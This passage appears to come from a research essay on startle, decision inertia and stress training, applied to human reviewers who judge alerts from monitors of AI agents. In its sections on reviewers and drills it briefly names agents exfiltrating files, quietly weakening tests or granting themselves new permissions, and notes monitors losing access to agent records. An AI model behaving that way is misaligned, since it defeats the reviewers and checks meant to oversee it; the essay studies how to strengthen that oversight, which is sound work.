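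Landman's thesis reports a simulator test with 20 airline pilots who had just had refresher training. Each had to recover from a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The pilots followed the recovery procedure less closely when the stall was unexpected. Their heart rates rose by similar amounts in both cases, so a difference in bodily stress does not readily explain the result. Even when they expected the stall, all 20 immediately tried to roll the wings level, contrary to the procedure.

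In another simulator experiment, *Pathological Reactions* (Martin, Murray and Bates, 2013), researchers startled 18 pilots just before the height at which they had to see the runway or abandon the landing. Five performed normally, six were slightly slow, and seven either acted impulsively or were much too slow. Three pilots kept descending to below 100 feet above the ground. With so few pilots, the true share who would perform as badly as those seven could be anywhere from about 20% to 61%. Startle does not always make people slow, since an impulsive pilot among the seven abandoned the landing immediately while others delayed.

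Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, measured how much startle slows people. Twenty-six professional pilots each flew eight short simulated flights. During the emergencies they heard a number every 2.5 seconds and had to press a button once if it was odd and twice if it was even. The table gives the results for four of the flights, and its last column shows how much longer the pilots took to respond than when they did the same task on the runway.

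| Event | Startle rating (1–5) | Surprise rating (1–5) | Extra response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal take-off | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.13 s |
| Lightning strike | 3.3 | 3.4 | 0.12 s |
| False stall alarm | 2.9 | 4.3 | 0.29 s |
| Engine failure | 2.8 | 4.0 | 0.46 s |

Within the same event, each extra point on the startle scale was associated with responses about 0.05 seconds slower, so the difference between the bottom and the top of the scale would be only 0.2 seconds. Lightning was the most startling event, yet the pilots responded about as fast as on a normal take-off. The engine failure, which they had to correct by hand, slowed them far more. So the work an emergency creates may delay people more than the fright does.

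Surprise had no separate effect on response times, but this does not necessarily contradict the explanation in terms of frames. A pilot can tell odd numbers from even ones while completely misunderstanding why the aircraft is behaving strangely. Chen and colleagues also suggest that their events may not have been complex enough to require much rethinking.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigators, the BEA (2012), reconstructed the flight's last minutes from its recorders. The aircraft lost reliable speed readings at high altitude, probably because ice crystals had blocked its sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. The crew needed to lower the nose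 to recover, and the BEA notes that crews are expected to react to a stall warning within a few seconds.

| Time since the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The stall warning sounds briefly, twice |
| 46 s | The warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds |
| About 1 min 40 s | The warning stops as the speed readings become invalid |
| About 2 min 12 s | The pilot lowers the nose, the readings return and the warning sounds again |
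| 4 min 23 s | The recording ends |

Neither co-pilot ever mentioned the stall warning. They did not freeze, but their actions did not fit the problem. While the warning sounded, the one at the controls applied full power and struggled to keep the wings level, but he also kept raising the nose. The other called for the captain, who was resting, and briefly took over the controls.

The BEA offers several possible reasons for this, none of them certain because nobody survived. The crew may not have taken in the warning among the other sounds, including a second alarm. They may have distrusted it after the two brief warnings at the start. A display that suggests how to steer was indicating that the pilots should raise the nose, which could have made the warning seem wrong. The pilot at the controls may have mistaken the noise and vibration for signs of flying too fast. He may also have believed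 that this aircraft could not stall, because its computers normally prevent it. That protection was lost when the speed readings failed.

The pilots' cross-checks gave conflicting results. The BEA found that crews in earlier incidents had also frequently doubted the relevance of stall warnings. This differs from the usual cry-wolf effect because instruments that seemed to contradict the alarm may have mattered more than the alarm's past reliability.

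The warning's design made matters worse. It stopped when the stall deepened, because the computers no longer had valid readings, and started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. To someone who did not know the reason, lowering the nose would have seemed to cause the problem. The captain had returned by then, and the BEA concludes that the repeated starts and stops added to his confusion. Designers of monitors for AI agents can avoid similar confusion by showing reviewers when a monitor has lost access to an agent's records. Otherwise, reviewers may take a lack of alerts as a sign that all is well.

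Landman quotes the BEA's conclusion that startle played a major part in the loss of control and in the pilots' difficulty in understanding the situation. But startle alone cannot easily explain the whole accident, because the long stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. Martin and colleagues estimate that a severe startle impairs people for up to 30 seconds, and Landman cites an older result of at least 30 seconds. Startle explains the abrupt first control movements better than the later failure to recognise the stall, although each new alarm may have startled the crew again.

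### People who stay passive

In disasters, some people seem to make no attempt to save themselves. Martin and colleagues describe survivors' accounts of an oil-rig fire and a sinking ship, in which some people seemed paralysed even when others encouraged or shouted at them. The accounts come from a 2004 paper by the psychologist John Leach, who explained the behaviour partly by the time people need to work out a response to a situation they have never faced. Martin and colleagues also cite the paper for an estimate that 10% to 15% of people behave this way when their lives are in danger.

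That estimate is only a rough guide. Survivors were trying to escape while they watched the others, and many of those who stayed passive died and could not explain their inaction. A person who sits still may be terrified, but may also be injured, overcome by smoke, waiting for instructions or unconvinced that the danger is real. Researchers have also seen some passengers do nothing in simulated evacuations, where mortal fear cannot be the reason, so some of the inaction in real disasters may have causes other than mortal fear.

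Trained professionals sometimes become passive as well. One airline pilot told Martin's team about a captain who stopped responding during a landing approach while the aircraft sank towards an apartment building. The first officer tried to take over and hit him. The captain recovered only when the building came into view, and narrowly avoided it.

Denial, in which a person ignores or disbelieves the signs of danger, was more common in these interviews. Pilots recalled it in 15 of 45 critical events, and it soon passed every time. But the researchers could interview only survivors, so they would have missed any pilot who died because the denial lasted.

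### Commanders who keep deliberating

Emergency service commanders resemble reviewers more than passengers on a sinking ship do, since they often direct others from a safe place. The psychologists Nicola Power and Laurence Alison call it decision inertia when commanders keep deliberating although they could and should choose. This is a particular risk when every option could end badly. For example, a fire commander may have to choose between sending a crew into a building that could collapse and leaving people trapped inside.

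The evidence comes largely from interviews and simulated incidents, which can show how commanders get stuck, but not how often it happens or how much harm it does. Hindsight is also a problem, because a delay is easy to call inertia if it ended badly and patience if it ended well.

A fair test needs a standard for how long someone should deliberate. One more check is worthwhile as long as

*p* × *g* > *c*

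where *p* is the chance that the check turns a wrong decision into a right one, *g* is the harm that this would prevent, and *c* is the harm that the delay is likely to cause. Suppose a reviewer is deciding whether to stop an AI agent, a wrong decision would do 100 units of harm, and each minute's delay costs one unit on average. A five-minute check with a 10% chance of correcting the decision is worth 10 units and costs 5, so the reviewer should make it. Once the reviewer has read everything relevant, reading it again might have only a 1% chance of correcting the decision. It would be worth one unit and still cost 5, so the reviewer should decide.

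By this standard, taking another five minutes can be good judgement early in a review and inertia later. If the reviewer can pause the agent with little harm, *c* falls and a longer review becomes reasonable. But the reviewer may also put off pausing the agent, for fear of disrupting a customer's work.

### Whether reviewers at a desk could freeze

None of the experiments on freezing, startle or surprise involved people overseeing AI systems. The studies of AI reviewers described earlier recorded decisions and response times, not heart rate or movement. These reactions may also affect people at a review desk, where the danger is to a project, a patient or the reviewer's career, but this is still a hypothesis.

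Defensive freezing does not seem to require a threat of injury. Gladwin and colleagues cite research in which people froze in response to angry faces, and Ly, Roijendijk and colleagues (2017), in *Incident experience predicts freezing-like responses in firefighters*, studied freezing by showing 40 firefighters unpleasant pictures. But an angry face is an immediate social threat, whereas a reviewer's mistake may have consequences only weeks later. Even if reviewers froze for a few seconds, the shooting experiments give little reason to expect a long delay. A frightened reviewer might instead be quicker to stop harmless runs, as the police recruits were quicker to shoot people holding phones.

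A slower heartbeat would not prove that a reviewer was freezing. Hashemi and colleagues note that the heart also slows when people pay close attention before a decision, even without any threat. Body sway is not useful for someone sitting in a chair, so researchers would need another measure of stillness.

Startle depends on how the alert arrives. A new line in a queue of flagged transcripts is unlikely to startle anyone, but a loud alarm or a telephone call at three in the morning could. Designers can largely prevent startle by avoiding sudden, loud signals where a few seconds' delay does not matter. In hospitals, where seconds sometimes matter, a conspicuous sound may be worth the risk of startling staff.

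Surprise is much more likely at a desk. A reviewer who has dismissed hundreds of harmless alerts is used to assuming that the agent was fetching a package or running a routine test. When an alert is real, they may explain the evidence away for the same reason that the students with the life-support simulator overlooked readings that contradicted a wrong diagnosis. The reviewer would not look frozen, and might close the alert faster than usual.

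Decision inertia also seems a plausible cause of delay. Stopping an agent may leave a customer's database unusable, while letting it run may expose private data, and the reviewer may have to answer for either. Decision inertia requires only a choice between bad outcomes, not physical danger, so it is a better candidate than defensive freezing to explain delays of minutes or hours. But nobody has established how often it affects people who review AI.

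In the OpenAI incident described at the beginning, the run continued for 2.5 hours after a person started reviewing the alert. Measured episodes of defensive freezing last seconds, and the worst effects of startle seem to last around half a minute, so neither could explain more than a tiny part of those 2.5 hours. Uncertainty about what the agent was doing, a lack of authority to stop it or a reluctance to choose could each last that long.

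### Telling the causes apart in a log

An organisation that records only the time between an alert and a decision cannot tell these causes apart. A fuller log would record what reviewers opened, when they scrolled, whether they were working on something else, and any action they started but did not finish.

| Cause of the delay | What the log might show | What should shorten the delay |
|---|---|---|
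| Uncertainty | The reviewer keeps opening new evidence | Clearer evidence |
| Decision inertia | The reviewer returns to the same evidence, or starts to stop the run and cancels | A cheap pause, or a second person who can decide |
| Startle | Errors or slow actions in the first half-minute after a sudden alert | A less abrupt alert |
| Defensive freezing | Seconds without any input, then a rapid response | Unknown for desk work |
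| Other work | No activity on this alert, but activity elsewhere | Fewer tasks |

These patterns are predictions, and some overlap. A reviewer reading a long page may not touch the mouse for a minute, which looks the same in the log as freezing or leaving the room. Someone who returns to the same record may be checking a detail they missed, not avoiding a decision. Logs can show which delays to investigate, but the organisation will usually have to ask the reviewer what happened.

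Researchers could test whether uncertainty causes the delay by giving reviewers flagged runs that are identical except that some have records containing decisive evidence and others have ambiguous records. If reviewers decide promptly when the evidence is decisive, uncertainty was the main cause of the delay. If they still wait, researchers could add a pause button that has little downside. Reviewers should then act if they were avoiding a choice between two options with serious downsides.

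A reviewer who believes that a mistake could damage a live hospital system has good reason to check for longer than one working on a test copy, because *g* in the formula is larger. A longer delay when the stakes are higher is therefore not enough to show freezing. To show that fear caused the delay, researchers would have to find that the reviewer learned nothing new during it and had bodily signs of freezing that did not appear in an equally demanding case without a threat.

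Such an experiment would probably understate what happens in a real emergency. Landman points out that pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong, and that researchers cannot ethically make them believe they are in real danger. Reviewers in a drill would likewise know that no patient or customer could come to harm. Logs from real incidents avoid this problem, but serious incidents are rare and differ from one another in many ways.

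## Whether training under simulated pressure helps

A drill could prepare reviewers for a real emergency even if it frightens them less. Pressure training means practising a task under deliberately created stress, such as a deadline, noise, a critical observer or the threat of pain. Its supporters claim that people who practise under pressure perform better under later stress than people who practise the same amount without pressure.

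Almost any practice improves performance, so a company whose reviewers get better after a month of stressful drills can't tell whether the stress contributed. To find out, it would need to compare them with a second group that judged the same cases for the same number of hours in calm conditions.

Calm practice may not be enough. Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans (2011), in *Training with anxiety*, cite reports that American police officers hit the target more than 90% of the time on low-pressure shooting tests, but only about half the time or less on duty. Stress may not explain the whole gap, because targets on duty may also be moving or hard to see.

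### The three stages of stress exposure training

Driskell and Johnston, in *Stress Exposure Training*, set out a programme that adapts a therapy called stress inoculation training, which psychologists developed in the 1970s to treat phobias. It has three stages:

1. **Information.** Trainees learn how stress is likely to feel, what will probably happen in the stressful situation and what they can do about it.
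2. **Skills.** They practise what the situation will demand, such as keeping their attention on the task, dividing time between tasks or deciding quickly.
3. **Graded exposure.** They use those skills under stress that rises step by step towards real conditions.

For someone who reviews AI agents, the information stage might cover the urge to close an alert because the queue is growing. The skills stage might teach a short sequence of checks, starting with what the agent has changed and whether anyone can undo it. In the last stage, the reviewer would judge flagged runs with ten minutes for each, then five, then with a second alert arriving halfway through.

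The training increases stress gradually because too much early on can interfere with learning. Driskell and Johnston also cite research by Keinan suggesting that stress training works only if trainees succeed at the task during practice. Training with a deadline that nobody can meet would mostly teach reviewers to expect failure.

Drilling people after they have mastered a task can reduce errors, but they may then persist with the drilled response when it is no longer the right one. Soldiers who kept practising how to take apart and reassemble a machine gun after they had mastered it made 65% fewer errors eight weeks later than a control group. Driskell and Johnston also describe a 1984 experiment by Zakay and Wooler in which practice without a deadline improved decisions made without a deadline, but not decisions made under time pressure. A company that trains its reviewers on sample transcripts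 without a deadline could get the same result.

Trainees also need to practise a method they will have time to use. In a 1997 experiment, Johnston, Driskell and Salas taught some people to look quickly at a few options, and others to search thoroughly and weigh every alternative. The people taught the quick method did better on a task that resembled real decisions with little time and unclear information. The quick method would not suit every review, since decisive evidence may come near the end of an agent's record.

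### What the meta-analyses found

*The Effect of Stress Inoculation Training on Anxiety and Performance* (Saunders, Driskell and colleagues, 1996) combined the results of 37 studies with 1,837 participants. It expressed each effect as a correlation, where zero means the training made no difference. The last column below converts the correlations into standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread, assuming the groups were of equal size.

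| Outcome | Correlation | Approximate benefit in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Less anxiety about the task itself, such as an exam or a speech | 0.51 | 1.2 |
| Less anxiety in general at the time | 0.37 | 0.8 |
| Better performance | 0.30 | 0.6 |

The training calmed people more than it improved their work. Extra sessions reduced anxiety further but did not improve performance further. Studies in which people imagined the stressful situation found a large drop in anxiety about the task (a correlation of 0.61) and little improvement in performance (0.16). When people acted the situation out, anxiety fell less (0.27) and performance improved more (0.48). An organisation that judges its training by how confident reviewers feel could therefore rate a course highly even if it does little for their decisions.

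The 1996 analysis is weak evidence for the claim about equal practice. Only 11 of its tests measured performance, and in nine of those the comparison group received no contact between joining the study and the final measurements. The training also taught coping skills, so the gains may have come from the teaching rather than the exposure to stress.

Low, Sandercock and colleagues, in *Pressure Training for Performance Domains* (2021), came much closer to testing it. They included only studies in which people physically practised a skill under pressure and the control group practised the same amount. Fourteen studies qualified, ten in sport and four in policing, with 394 participants in total. The most common source of pressure was being judged, for instance by a coach, followed by rewards and forfeits.

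People who had practised under pressure did better on a later test under pressure than the control group, by 0.85 standard deviations on average. Without one study of trainees for an armed police unit, which had an exceptionally large effect, the benefit was 0.67 (uncertainty range 0.41 to 0.94). At 0.67, the average person who practised under pressure would do better than about 75% of the control group. In a golf experiment with an effect close to the overall average, people who practised under pressure holed over 2.5 more putts out of 25.

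These studies were small, with 28 participants on average. If the true benefit is 0.67, a study of that size with two equal groups would reach statistical significance only about 40% of the time. Yet Low and colleagues report that in an earlier review of ways to prevent athletes from failing under pressure, eight of nine studies of pressure training found significant improvements. If those nine were about as small, that many successes would be unlikely by chance, which suggests that some unsuccessful studies were never published. Low and colleagues found no significant sign of this bias in their own 14 studies, but their check can easily miss it with so few studies.

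Almost all the studies tested people shortly after training and under the same kind of pressure they had practised with. More training did not clearly help. In the three studies with more than five sessions, the average benefit was 0.42, but the results varied so much that the true effect could be anywhere from harmful to very helpful.

### Opponents who shoot back

Only one study in the meta-analysis, a police experiment by Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans, tested people again months later. Twenty-seven Dutch officers fired at targets attached either to a mannequin or to an instructor in protective clothing, who occasionally shot back with painful soap cartridges. Between the first and second tests, everyone had four one-hour training sessions and fired 48 rounds. Thirteen officers trained against opponents who shot back, and the other 14 did the same exercises with mannequins and cardboard targets.

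| | Before training | Just after training | Four months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained under threat: hits when the opponent could shoot | 79% | 85% | 86% |
| Trained without threat: hits when the opponent could shoot | 75% | 71% | 88% |
| Trained under threat: accuracy lost because of the threat | 14 points | 6 points | 3 points |
| Trained without threat: accuracy lost because of the threat | 15 points | 17 points | 4 points |

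Just after training, the officers who had practised under threat were clearly ahead of the control group. Four months later they had kept their gains, but the control group had caught up. Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans suggest that the control group had learned from the tests themselves, since each officer had by then fired 80 shots at somebody who could shoot back. Both groups were accurate throughout when nobody shot back, so a general improvement in shooting is unlikely to explain the gains.

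If that is right, the experiment supports pressure training, though the officers in the control group learned to cope with the threat from two short tests, without any course. The experiment also didn't measure the lasting benefit of the course, because nobody went four months without facing the threat in a test. After the training, officers were only slightly less anxious than before when the opponent could shoot, so they seem to have learned to shoot well while anxious.

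Exposure to stress without practice may not be enough. Low and colleagues describe an experiment in which darts players who practised under pressure kept up their performance on a later test under pressure, while players who experienced the pressure without practising their throws under it got worse.

### When the stress or the task changes

No drill can reproduce every emergency, so the value of pressure training depends on how far its benefits carry over to new situations. Driskell, Johnston and Salas (2001), in *Does stress training generalize to novel settings?*, tested this in two experiments. In the first, people trained under either noise or time pressure and then worked under the other stressor. In the second, they trained on one task under stress and then did a different task. The gains carried over in both experiments. But the experiments compared people's later scores with their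 own scores before training, so ordinary practice could have produced some of the improvement.

For *Stress Training Improves Performance During a Stressful Flight*, McClernon, McCauley and colleagues (2011) taught thirty people who had never flown to hold a course in a simulator. Half of them then put a foot in water at 9°C, learned to breathe normally and concentrate on the instruments, and flew the simulator with the foot still in the water. The control group got the same practice without the cold water. After a break of about ten minutes, everyone went to a light aircraft, where an instructor took off and handed over the controls for 15 minutes.

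The people who had trained in cold water flew more smoothly, according to the aircraft's recordings. The instructors, who did not know which group anyone was in, also rated them higher. This is good evidence that training with one source of stress can help with another, at least on the same day. Only the cold-water group learned ways to cope, so it is unclear whether the discomfort or the advice helped them.

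A larger police study found no such benefit. Voigt and Zinner (2023, *How to Improve Decision Making and Acting Under Stress*) gave 84 German officers and recruits 16 hours of knife-defence training. For one group, the trainers added a knife that gave electric shocks, several attackers, observation by supervisors and attacks in quick succession. The other group did the same exercises without these additions. Before and after the course, every participant had to deal with a suspect who suddenly drew a knife, and three instructors scored videos of their responses.

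Both groups improved by more than a point on a five-point scale. The instructors' estimate of the officers' chance of survival rose from 43% to 69% in the group that trained under stress and from 33% to 63% in the control group. The added stress made no significant difference, and the control group's overall scores rose slightly more. Only about 50 officers had scores from both tests, too few to rule out a moderate benefit, and the recruits were grouped by class, not at random. The control group also felt some stress in training, rating it at 43 out of 100, against 65 in the other group.

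Voigt and Zinner offer two explanations. Their officers had to decide what to do as well as do it. Their final test also differed from the exercises, whereas most earlier studies repeated the training conditions in the final test. The content of the training may matter too.

| Study | Stress in training | Stress in the later test | Ways of coping taught? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans | Opponent who shoots back | The same | No | Better than calm training at first, equal after four months |
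| Driskell and colleagues | Noise or time pressure | The same, then the other | Yes | Gains survived the change |
| McClernon and colleagues | Cold water | A first flight at the controls | Yes | Better than calm training |
| Voigt and Zinner | Shock knife, observers, several attackers | A different knife attack | No | No better than calm training |

In these four studies, the benefits of training carried over to new conditions when trainers taught people how to handle stress, but not when they only added stress. The studies are too few, and differ in too many other ways, to establish a rule. If the pattern holds, a company that only adds a countdown to its training exercises should expect less benefit than one that also teaches reviewers what to do when time is short.

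### Surprise and variety

Pilots practise emergencies in simulators, but often in a predictable form. In 2013, Casner, Geven and Williams gave airline pilots familiar emergencies, such as a stall or an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded well and in similar ways when an emergency came as it had in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when it came unexpectedly. They knew the procedures, but their drills had not required them to recognise which one they needed.

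In 2018, Landman and colleagues found that pilots who had practised in unpredictable and varied scenarios did better on a later test that took them by surprise than pilots who had practised in predictable ones. This suggests that variety and surprise may matter as much as stress, though the groups were small.

Firefighters' stress followed a similar pattern. Safety+Health's *Firefighters need more effective training* describes research in which trainees reported less stress and fewer problems when they repeated a drill, but their stress returned to its earlier level in a new scenario because they had become used to one particular fire. The researchers recommended practicing in a variety of situations, including unexpected changes.

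Predictable drills could do AI reviewers more harm than good. If every drill involves an agent that sends files to an unknown address, reviewers may learn to look for unknown addresses and feel prepared for any emergency. An agent that quietly weakens a test or gives itself new permissions would then surprise them. Varied drills would make them work out what kind of problem they face each time, which is the step the pilots failed at.

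### Stress and judgement

Much of the police evidence is about aim, but a reviewer's job is to make decisions. All four police studies in the meta-analysis by Low and colleagues trained shooting skills. But threat also biases the decision to shoot, as it did with the police recruits described earlier. In *Shoot or don't shoot* (2011), officers who risked being hit by small plastic bullets were more likely to shoot surrendering suspects. Training officers to shoot faster and more accurately would not protect those suspects.

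Recent studies of realistic police scenarios disagree on whether stress worsens judgement. *A Reasonable Officer* (2022) put 122 Canadian officers through a scenario that could call for lethal force. Their average score was 59%, and 27% made at least one error in the use of lethal force. Officers with stronger physical stress reactions did worse. The results for more training and longer service were mixed, but the officers' earlier training was not randomly assigned, so the study cannot show how it affected their performance.

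*Physiological stress differentially impacts cognitive performance* (Marlatte, Di Nota and Andersen, 2025) analysed 57 Canadian officers in two scenarios where holding fire was the right choice. Officers with higher heart rates before and during the scenario understood the situation better and made better decisions, but were worse at keeping track of where things were. A raised heart rate can reflect effort and attention as well as fear, so lowering it is a poor goal for training.

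In the same study, officers whose hearts beat faster during the discussion afterwards remembered less of what they had seen and done. An AI company that questions a reviewer straight after a serious incident may likewise get an incomplete account, which is another reason to keep a detailed log.

### A trial with AI reviewers

None of these experiments trained people to judge alerts from AI systems. Unlike police officers and pilots, reviewers sit at a desk, rarely fear injury and may have minutes to decide. Some of their difficulties would also remain after any training. If checking 109 alerts properly takes 11 hours, a reviewer trained under pressure still cannot do it in eight, although a better order of checks might shorten the work.

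A trial could assign reviewers at random to four groups, so that it tests variety as well as pressure:

| Group | Pressure during practice | Incidents during practice |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | A few kinds, in a predictable order |
| B | None | Many kinds, in an unpredictable order |
| C | Deadline, observer and competing alerts | A few kinds, in a predictable order |
| D | Deadline, observer and competing alerts | Many kinds, in an unpredictable order |

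Everyone would attend four one-hour sessions over four weeks, reviewing 12 transcripts in each and seeing the correct answer after every decision. The observer could be a senior colleague who asks reviewers to justify their choices, since the sports studies often use judgement by others as an inexpensive source of pressure. Reviewers would rate their stress after each session so the researchers could check that the pressure had worked.

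A deadline makes it hard to keep practice equal, because people who must hurry spend less time on each transcript. The trial could allow every group five minutes per transcript. Reviewers in groups C and D would have to decide within two minutes and could use the other three to go back over the transcript. All four groups should learn the same order of checks and the same ways of coping with stress. Otherwise the trial would repeat the problem in the cold-water experiment.

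The main test should come three months after the course and use kinds of incident that nobody had practised. It could recreate the day in the earlier example, with 109 alerts to judge in eight hours, 9 of them real. The pressure should also differ from the training, for instance through calls from a customer who wants the agent left running. Half of each group would also take a similar test just after the course. The other half would skip it, because the police experiment suggests that a stressful test can itself be training, and their results would show what the course achieves without further practice.

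Reviewers would judge a matched set of alerts without a deadline on a separate day. If the groups that practised under pressure did better on both days, they probably learned to review better in general. If they did better only on the stressful day, the training protected their judgement against stress.

The researchers should count how often reviewers stop the agent on real alerts and how often they stop harmless runs. Suppose reviewers trained under pressure stop 7 of the 9 harmful runs instead of 6, but 15 of the 100 harmless ones instead of 5. They have prevented one more harmful run but made ten more needless stops, which is worthwhile only if a harmful run does more than ten times as much damage as a needless stop. Both kinds of stop also become more common when people merely demand less evidence before acting, as the police officers seem to have done under threat. The researchers should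 also record reviewers' confidence, mainly to see whether it rises faster than their accuracy.

Nine real alerts are too few to grade an individual. Someone who catches 60% of real alerts in the long run would catch anywhere from 4 to 8 of the 9 on about nine days out of ten. The trial therefore has to compare averages, and the number of people it needs depends on the size of the benefit. For a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between two halves of the participants, a rough rule is:

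people in each half = 16 ÷ (benefit in standard deviations)²

Detecting a benefit of 0.67 would take about 36 people in each half of the trial. But small published studies tend to exaggerate benefits, and reviewing transcripts is very different from shooting or putting, so the trial should be able to detect a benefit half as large. That takes about 143 people in each half, or 286 in total. The trial can test both pressure and variety with the same people, because groups A and B together form the comparison for pressure, and groups A and C the comparison for variety. Testing whether variety helps more when combined with pressure would take many more people.

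Few AI companies are likely to have 286 people who review agents' records, so several would have to run the trial together or recruit outsiders with similar skills. A single company could supply 36 people for each half, but a trial of that size would fail to detect the smaller benefit about seven times in ten.

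## Whether repeated practice with alarms and planted errors helps

Practice usually improves performance, and a reviewer who handles 100 alerts a day gets more of it than most training courses provide. Yet people who repeatedly see the same warnings or approval requests tend to respond to them less carefully. Repetition can have both effects because what people learn from it depends on whether they find out how each case turned out.

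| What the reviewer experiences | What it teaches | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Many alerts or requests, with no word on which mattered | Skipping a check rarely has consequences | Less checking |
| Faults, real or planted, with feedback | The system fails in this particular way | More checking for that kind of failure |
| A warning in words that the system can fail | Failure is possible | Little change |

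Manzey and colleagues describe how routine work can train people not to check an automated aid. Good advice raises their trust, so they put less effort into checking it. With a reliable aid, this usually has no bad consequences, and the saved effort encourages them to check even less. Noticing a failure has the opposite effect, and a much stronger one. In the life-support experiments, trust needed about 20 correct diagnoses to recover from a single wrong one.

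The failure has to be noticed to have this effect. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, early errors that nobody pointed out made no difference.

### Meeting failures or hearing about them

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) compared these two kinds of preparation with 24 people using the life-support simulation. Everyone heard that the automated aid could fail, but only one group saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. That group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. It is less clear whether it also followed fewer wrong diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of the participants followed one in the test, but that is about five people, too few to compare the groups usefully.

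In Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, the aid failed in a different way during training, by giving no alert for two of the ten faults presented to one group of engineering students. These students had to write down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had done. Both groups got the same verbal warning, but the other group's aid caught all ten faults.

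In the test, the aid flagged nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced silent failures in training. Three faults later the aid missed another, and the two groups did about equally well (22% and 18% overlooked it). The students who had only heard the warning had apparently learned from the first miss what the others had learned in training.

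The aid gave a wrong diagnosis for the last fault, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Students who had experienced silent failures looked at the system's readings more often while the aid was silent, about 19 times a minute compared with 14 for the other students. But once the aid gave a diagnosis, they checked it no more thoroughly than the others.

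| Failure met in training | Checking while the aid was silent | Checking the aid's diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis | No clear change | More |
| Silence during a fault | More | No change |

The students evidently decided separately whether to trust the aid's alarm and whether to trust its diagnosis. Training reviewers only on false alerts might therefore teach them to question alerts without making them more likely to check transcripts the monitor did not flag. The training would also need to include harmful transcripts that the monitor missed.

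Practice in which the aid sometimes failed reduced automation bias in the larger Berlin experiment but did not eliminate it. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is too pessimistic about this kind of practice. It concludes that simple practice cannot overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, which seems right for practice with an aid that always works and for verbal warnings.

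### Planted threats in airport X-ray screening

Airports plant fake threats in routine baggage screening on a large scale. In threat image projection, an X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues report in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that this is usually done to 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether the item was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it; otherwise, staff inspect the bag. Screeners who miss a planted item also get a message, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*.

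The planted items give screeners regular feedback, which real threats are too rare to provide. They also make threats more common, which should counter the tendency to miss rare items. In an experiment described in Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, airport screeners searched several sets of bags, only one of which contained many banned objects. They did better on that set, and the improvement lasted when banned objects became rare again.

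That experiment used a burst of frequent targets, whereas airports scatter theirs. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* compares the two arrangements. In its first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes, and a T appeared in one display in ten. Adding 50 displays with feedback, either in a block or scattered through the work, helped the students find more of the real targets. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, so the students were not simply saying "yes" more often.

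But the benefit was narrow. When students had to look for both a T and an O, the gain for each letter depended on how often it was planted. Eye tracking showed that students looked more readily at shapes resembling the letters they had often seen planted, but did not inspect more of the display. By analogy, planting only cases of data theft might make reviewers better at spotting it but no better at noticing an agent that has weakened a test.

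Showing that planted items help screeners catch real threats is harder, because airports that use the system have no comparison group without it. Buser and colleagues instead tested whether scores on planted items reflect real detection ability. They analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, along with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items through in their baggage. Screeners found the item in 79% of the covert tests. The odds of passing were nearly 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in a screener's score on planted images.

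The average score on planted images also rose over the four years, to above 90%. Screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognise the images. The airport drew on libraries of about 1,000 images and replaced at least a tenth of them each year, so many of the images had been in use for a long time. Buser and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

### Simulated phishing

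Employers use planted errors against phishing, fraudulent email that tries to get people to click a harmful link or give away a password. The employer sends a harmless imitation, and anyone who clicks sees a page of advice. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested this on more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system over eight months. They compared four kinds of advice page with a control group that saw only an error message after clicking.

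Employees who got the advice pages were only 1.7 percentage points less likely to click, on average. At the average click rates across the ten emails, about 138 of 1,000 untrained people would click, compared with 121 of 1,000 trained people, and an attacker may need only one click. The wording of the email affected click rates far more than the training did. In the control group, about 2% clicked on a message about an Outlook password, and 31% on one about a change to the vacation policy.

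The weak result does not show that feedback on planted errors is useless, because most employees got very little of it. Only those who clicked on an email saw any advice, typically about a tenth of its recipients. More than half of visits to the advice pages ended within ten seconds, and people completed the training on only 24% of visits. Employees also received only one planted email a month, whereas the average airport screener was shown about 345 planted images in six months.

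People who completed interactive phishing training were 19% less likely to click on a later phishing email, but Ho and colleagues acknowledge that these people may have been more careful to begin with. People who completed several sessions of the non-interactive training were more likely to click later, which is probably no stronger evidence of harm than the first result is of benefit.

Earlier trials were no more encouraging. Ho and colleagues describe a 15-month study of 14,000 employees by Lain and colleagues, in which people who received this kind of training clicked more often than those who did not. A smaller follow-up found a slight improvement, but emails that only warned of consequences for failing future tests worked just as well, so much of the benefit may come from occasional reminders. The hospital system's annual security course did not seem to work even as a reminder, since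 employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it a year before.

### Alarm training for nurses

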